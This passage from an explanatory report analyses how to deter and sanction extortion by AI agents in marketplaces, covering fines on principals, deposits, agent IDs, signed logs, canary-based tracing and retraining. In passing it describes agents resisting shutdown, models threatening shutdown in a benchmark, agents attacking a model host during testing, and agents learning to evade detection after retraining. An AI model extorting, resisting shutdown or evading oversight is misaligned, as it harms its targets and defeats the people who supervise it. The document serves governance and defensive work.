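|---|---|---|---|
| The punisher gets enough of the benefit itself | Its own share is above 5 | Boyd and Richerson's model | Free riding |
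| Punishers act only in sufficient numbers | Two split the cost and gain 0.5 each | Boyd and colleagues' model of coordinated punishment | Free riding |
| One member can punish more cheaply | Its cost is below 3 | Diekmann and Przepiorka's experiment with people | Defection |
| Agents can stay out | Trading elsewhere beats an unpoliced market but not a policed one | Hauert and colleagues' model | Free riding |
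| A fund can penalise those who do not pay | Refusing the levy costs more than 0.25 | Sigmund and colleagues' model | Free riding |
| Members can compare results with and without sanctions | Each agent sees what both markets earn | Lo Iacono and colleagues' experiment with people | Free riding |
| Punishing improves the punisher's standing | Extra business is worth more than 2 | Dasgupta and Musolesi's learning agents | Defection |
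| Punishing carries a direct reward | A bounty is worth more than 2 | Köster and colleagues' learning agents | Breaking a taboo |

None of this evidence comes from extortion, as the last column shows. A free rider harms everyone in the group about equally, while an extortioner does most of its harm to one target at a time, which should make the first condition easier to meet. Suppose punishing still brings the group 60, but the current target gets 22 of it and the other 19 agents get 2 each. The target then gains 17 by punishing alone, as long as it has the 5 needed to punish and the extortioner responds. The experiments on two-party disciplining partly support this, since people resisted extortioners even though it reduced their own payoffs, but many extortioners did not give in.

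Unlike the free riders in these models, an extortioner can threaten whoever punishes it. If that raises the expected cost of punishing from 5 to 8, two volunteers sharing the cost would each lose 1 instead of gaining 0.5, and they would need a third volunteer to gain anything. An extortioner can also extort only agents too weak to respond, so the agents best able to punish it have the least reason to do so. A common fund is less exposed to both tactics, because the extortioner cannot prevent punishment by threatening one contributor, and even the weakest agents can call on the fund.

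## What makes an AI agent punishable

A common fund can pay for punishment, but punishment deters extortion only if it takes away something the extortioner acts to keep. This usually works with people because they care about their money, freedom and reputation. An AI agent may not care about any of these. It can also escape penalties more easily if it can be copied or change its name.

### Why penalties for people may not work on an agent

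*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares AI agents with the human agents, such as employees and brokers, around whom lawyers built agency law. A human agent who misbehaves may lose their job, face a legal penalty such as a fine, or get a bad reputation. Kolt argues that these penalties are hard to apply to AI agents. Dismissing an AI agent may be expensive if the principal's business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist being shut down. Fines and prison would not obviously deter a program that does not value money or liberty by default, and some agents may not value their reputation either.

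Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A fine can therefore deter an agent if it reduces whatever the agent maximises. An agent told to earn as much as possible for its principal has a reason to avoid fines that come out of the principal's account, if it knows about them, but an agent told to fill a warehouse by Friday may ignore the same fines.

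Developers could give agents something of their own to lose, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest when handling its principal's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Extortion is a further objection, because an extortioner can threaten anything an agent values for itself. Several models in Manager Coercion Bench threatened Atlas with shutdown, and an agent that feared shutdown might well have given in.

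Kolt also points out that human agents often do harm because they are disloyal, while AI agents often do so because they are incompetent. An agent that threatens a supplier because it has misunderstood a contract needs correcting, and a larger fine will not improve its understanding.

### Fining the principal instead

One answer is to sanction the principal, the person or company the agent acts for. Principals care about money and reputation, and they choose the agent, write its instructions and can usually switch it off. An agent that is indifferent to fines may still avoid them if its principal has set it up to do so.

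Kolt supports making people and companies liable but finds that agency law provides only part of the rule for doing so. A principal is normally liable for harm an agent causes while acting within its authority, and for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising the agent. But if liability depends on the principal's degree of control, a principal can reduce its liability by controlling the agent less and blaming the agent's autonomy. Kolt suggests dividing liability among developers, deployers and users according to how well each could have prevented the harm and how able each is to pay for it. The law also usually limits liability to foreseeable harm, which may be too narrow for agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

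A large enough expected fine should deter a solvent principal from ordering extortion. It works less well on a principal that does not know its agent is extorting anyone. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to reduce cancellations, which discovers that guilt-laden messages keep customers from leaving and escalates to harassment. A principal whose agent drifted into extortion in this way never considered whether to make a threat, so the fine can only influence how closely the principal supervises the agent.

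Suppose the agent makes two threats a year, each worth 4.4 to the principal before any sanction, as in the shop example. If each threat has a 10 per cent chance of a fine of 50, the principal gains 8.8 a year and pays an average of 10 in fines. It would spend at most 1.2 a year on supervision to stop the threats. If supervision costs 5 a year, the fine has to be at least 69 to make it worthwhile. A fine that only just makes extortion unprofitable gives a principal who is unaware of the threats almost no reason to supervise. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, its principal is also a victim and deserves a fine only for carelessness.

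Some principals cannot pay their fines. A company that owns 10 loses at most 10 from a fine of 50, and a professional extortioner could set up such companies to limit its losses. The enforcement body could require a deposit in advance or a solvent guarantor for the agent's fines. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, mention insurers as one kind of company that might take some responsibility for an agent's actions.

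The enforcement body may also be unable to find the principal, because different parties hold different parts of the evidence. The target sees messages, accounts and network traffic. The vendor that runs the language model behind the agent has logs tied to a customer's account, but it does not see what the agent does elsewhere. Chocron and colleagues illustrate this with a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed strange behaviour in its test, but Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. Chocron and colleagues think investigators can trace individual cases, but not as fast as agents can produce them.

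In the earlier example of the stages from a threat to a sanction, the extortioner bore the sanction in 75 per cent of the cases it lost. If that share fell to 25 per cent because principals were harder to trace, the overall chance of a sanction would drop from about 10 per cent to 3.4 per cent, and the fine needed to deter the shop's rival would rise from about 44 to 131.

### A sanction costs no more than starting again

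An agent facing a fine can pay it or abandon its identity and start again. If it chooses whichever is cheaper, the sanction really costs it

min(F, i + r + b)

where F is the nominal fine, i is the price of a new identity, r is the value of the standing it loses and b is any deposit it forfeits. If a new identity costs 2, the lost standing is worth 5 and there is no deposit, a fine of 50 costs the agent 7.

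If a sanction has a real cost of 7 but only a 10 per cent chance of being imposed, it lowers the expected value of an extortion attempt worth 4.4 by only 0.7. The real cost has to reach 44 before the attempt is no longer profitable, so the marketplace needs a forfeitable deposit of at least 37 to make up the difference.

| Deposit | Cost of starting again | Real cost of a fine of 50 | Expected gain from the attempt |
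|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 27 | 27 | 1.7 |
| 37 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 60 | 67 | 50 | −0.6 |

Bluffing is harder to deter, because it brings in 6 per attempt on average. Deterring it takes a deposit of 53 and a fine of at least 60.

The deposit also has to grow with the number of threats one identity can make before the enforcement body acts. An extortioner that makes ten threats at once expects to gain 44. It can lose its identity only once, and the chance of that is 65 per cent if the reports succeed or fail independently, so the deposit would have to be about 61. For a hundred threats, it would have to be about 433. A deposit of 37 would still be enough if the marketplace allowed each new identity only one open deal at a time.

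A deposit needs someone trustworthy to hold it, but the holder does not have to know who the principal is or whether it has other assets. A deposit should therefore deter even an untraceable or insolvent principal, as long as the principal wants the money back. Like the law merchant's records, it has no effect on an extortioner that stays outside the marketplace. Honest principals also have to tie up money, and would lose the whole deposit if wrongly sanctioned.

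### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

An agent's standing has value because other agents treat it better than they treat a newcomer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why participants in a market where names are free may have to treat newcomers badly. In the paper's model, random pairs of players play the prisoner's dilemma every round, and newcomers replace players who leave for good. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects alone gets 2, while the partner loses 1.

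Every player can see the full record of every name. If players cannot change names, they can sustain full cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who cheated in the round before. If new names are free, a cheater can take a new one every round and keep earning a payoff of 2, as long as others trust newcomers.

Players could still cooperate fully for fear of a general collapse of cooperation, as in the first of Kandori's arrangements, but a single malicious player or mistake would trigger it. Friedman and Resnick prove that once such players or mistakes are possible, no equilibrium supports much more cooperation than a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players before anyone trusts them.

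Suppose that a tenth of the players are new each round, and that established players defect against newcomers, who cooperate with everyone. A newcomer's average payoff is −0.8 in its first round, compared with 1.1 for an established player. An established player that cheats another gains 1 but loses 1.9 in the next round by starting again as a newcomer, so cheating leaves it worse off unless it is likely to leave anyway. The average payoff across all players falls from 1 to 0.91. If half of the players were new each round, it would fall to 0.75. AI markets could be closer to the second case, because a principal might create a new agent for every task. Established players would defect against each of those agents unless it could show a link to a principal with a good record.

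Heavier dues could replace the deposit in the shop example. If standing were worth 42 instead of 5, starting again would cost the rival 44 without any deposit. But every honest newcomer would also have to give up 42 permanently to earn that standing, whereas the marketplace can return a deposit. Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees, which would let others trust newcomers but would exclude people who expect to gain little from taking part. A deposit also excludes honest principals that cannot raise the money.

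Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A certificate provider gives each person one name for each market, unrelated to the person's real name, and guarantees not to issue another. A cheat then cannot start again in that market under a new name, but people keep their privacy. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines a similar approach to abuse in online communities. For AI agents, the provider would have to limit identifiers per principal rather than per agent, because one principal can create any number of agents.

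### Identifiers tied to a principal

It isn't obvious what an AI agent's identifier should identify. *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a 2026 paper, considers using a hash (a short code computed from a model's weights) but points out that all agents running the same release share the same hash. Excluding an extortioner by its hash would therefore exclude every honest agent running that release.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance, roughly one chat session or one running agent with its own history. The ID could include past incidents and links to any agents the instance created. If an extortioner's agent created a thousand others to make threats, these links would let investigators trace them to the same source. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper adds identity binding, in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the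 agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it for legal action. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that identifiers could also link an action to the agent's developer and deployer, which would help a court divide liability as Kolt proposes.

Identifiers deter principals that want to keep trading under the same name, but only if services refuse or restrict agents without IDs. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues recommend concentrating on services where agents could do a lot of damage, such as those that make large payments or contact people. An extortioner can still borrow or steal an ID, and a stolen ID may lead investigators to an innocent principal. IDs could even help extortioners choose targets. According to the 2025 paper, leaked activity records could reveal which agents are the most valuable to attack.

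### Signed logs as evidence

A digital signature shows which key signed a message and whether anyone has altered the message since. If a marketplace delivers only signed messages, a target can hand over a threatening message as proof that it received it. A false reporter cannot forge a threat from another agent without that agent's key. The marketplace has to link each key to a principal and keep records long enough for an investigation. Each record could also include a code computed from the previous record, so that nobody could remove a message unnoticed.

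*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends that, from the start, platforms log agents' messages, actions such as bids, and memory changes. The paper is about collusion, but an enforcement body would need the same records to judge extortion.

Signed logs mainly deter explicit threats made inside the marketplace. An extortioner can make its demand elsewhere or claim that somebody stole its key. It can also switch to implicit extortion, which even a complete log may not prove.

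### Suspending credentials

A service can shut an agent out by revoking its credentials, such as an API key (a code that lets a program use the service). The service needs little evidence about the principal to do this, but revocation has little effect elsewhere. Chan and colleagues (2025) explain that existing credentials cannot link an agent's activity with one service to its activity with another. A shared ID would let other services block the agent too.

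Suspending the principal's account with the model vendor goes further, because it stops every agent that depends on that account. To find the account, which is the difficult part, Chocron and colleagues propose placing a "canary", a distinctive piece of content, where the agent will read it. For example, an authorised investigator could include an invented reference number in a reply to the extortioner, then ask the vendor to identify the account by searching a short period of its logs for that number.

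This worked almost perfectly in Chocron and colleagues' tests when the operator made no attempt to hide. A determined operator can rewrite incoming messages before the model sees them, so the researchers also build canaries out of information the agent needs for its task. Removing those canaries makes the agent worse at its job. The method suits extortion fairly well, because the extortioner has to read the target's replies to learn whether it will pay.

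Account suspension deters principals that rely on hosted models, and many of the most capable models are hosted. It has no effect on a principal that runs a model on its own computers. A suspended customer may also move to another vendor or open a new account, so the deterrent depends on how carefully vendors check customers' identities.

### Removing access to tools and markets

Idowu and colleagues suggest excluding offenders in stages. A platform could first restrict an agent to low-value or closely supervised dealings, then suspend it for a fixed period, and finally ban it permanently. It could also take away particular tools, memory or communication channels. The platform must control the agent's access for these measures to work, but the agent doesn't have to care about losing it, because an agent that can't send messages through a marketplace can't threaten anyone there.

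Punishing an agent deters its principal to a degree that depends on how much business the principal loses. A principal with one agent in one market could lose all its business, while one with a thousand agents in ten markets might lose very little. A principal could also relaunch the offending agent. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer that replaces a sanctioned "Model A" with "Model A.1" after changing 1 per cent of its parameters. There is no accepted standard for how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. A platform can avoid this question by banning the principal instead of the model.

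### Retraining

Retraining directly changes how an agent behaves, so it works even on an agent that is indifferent to penalties. A developer that retrains a hosted model can correct every copy it serves, whereas suspending one agent leaves the other copies unchanged. The developer needs examples of the conduct and must be willing to pay for the retraining.

Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to collude. Chica and colleagues then changed the programs' learning rule to penalize any price above the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as they increased the penalty. The penalty was easy to apply because it required no proof of collusion, but it would also have penalized an honest seller with a high price. Extortion has no measure as simple as a price, and an agent penalized in training for detected extortion might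 learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to extort.

A principal that wants its agent to extort can get around retraining by switching to another model, or by running an older copy of the same one if the weights are public. Retraining is therefore best suited to agents whose principals did not want the extortion. These are also the agents that fines affect least directly.

### What was in use by late 2026

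The table separates tools that services already use from those that Chan and colleagues, Chocron and colleagues, and Idowu and colleagues propose adding.

| Task | Already in use | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify an agent | User accounts and keys for individual services | An ID that follows an instance across services |
| Find its principal | Customer checks at banks, and legal requests to platforms and vendors | Canary searches, or an intermediary that holds verified names |
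| Establish what it did | Each company's own logs | Logs designed to show how agents dealt with one another |
| Stop it | Revoking a key or suspending an account | Blocking an ID across services, and exclusion in stages |

Progress on the proposals was slow. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* reported that frameworks for agent identity and accountability were at an early stage and that it was too soon to judge whether they would work at scale. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that other controls depend on.

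A common standard could still mislead people if the organisations that issue credentials are careless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. If extortioners were the agents most eager to get a credential, a marketplace that relied on it could end up trusting them.
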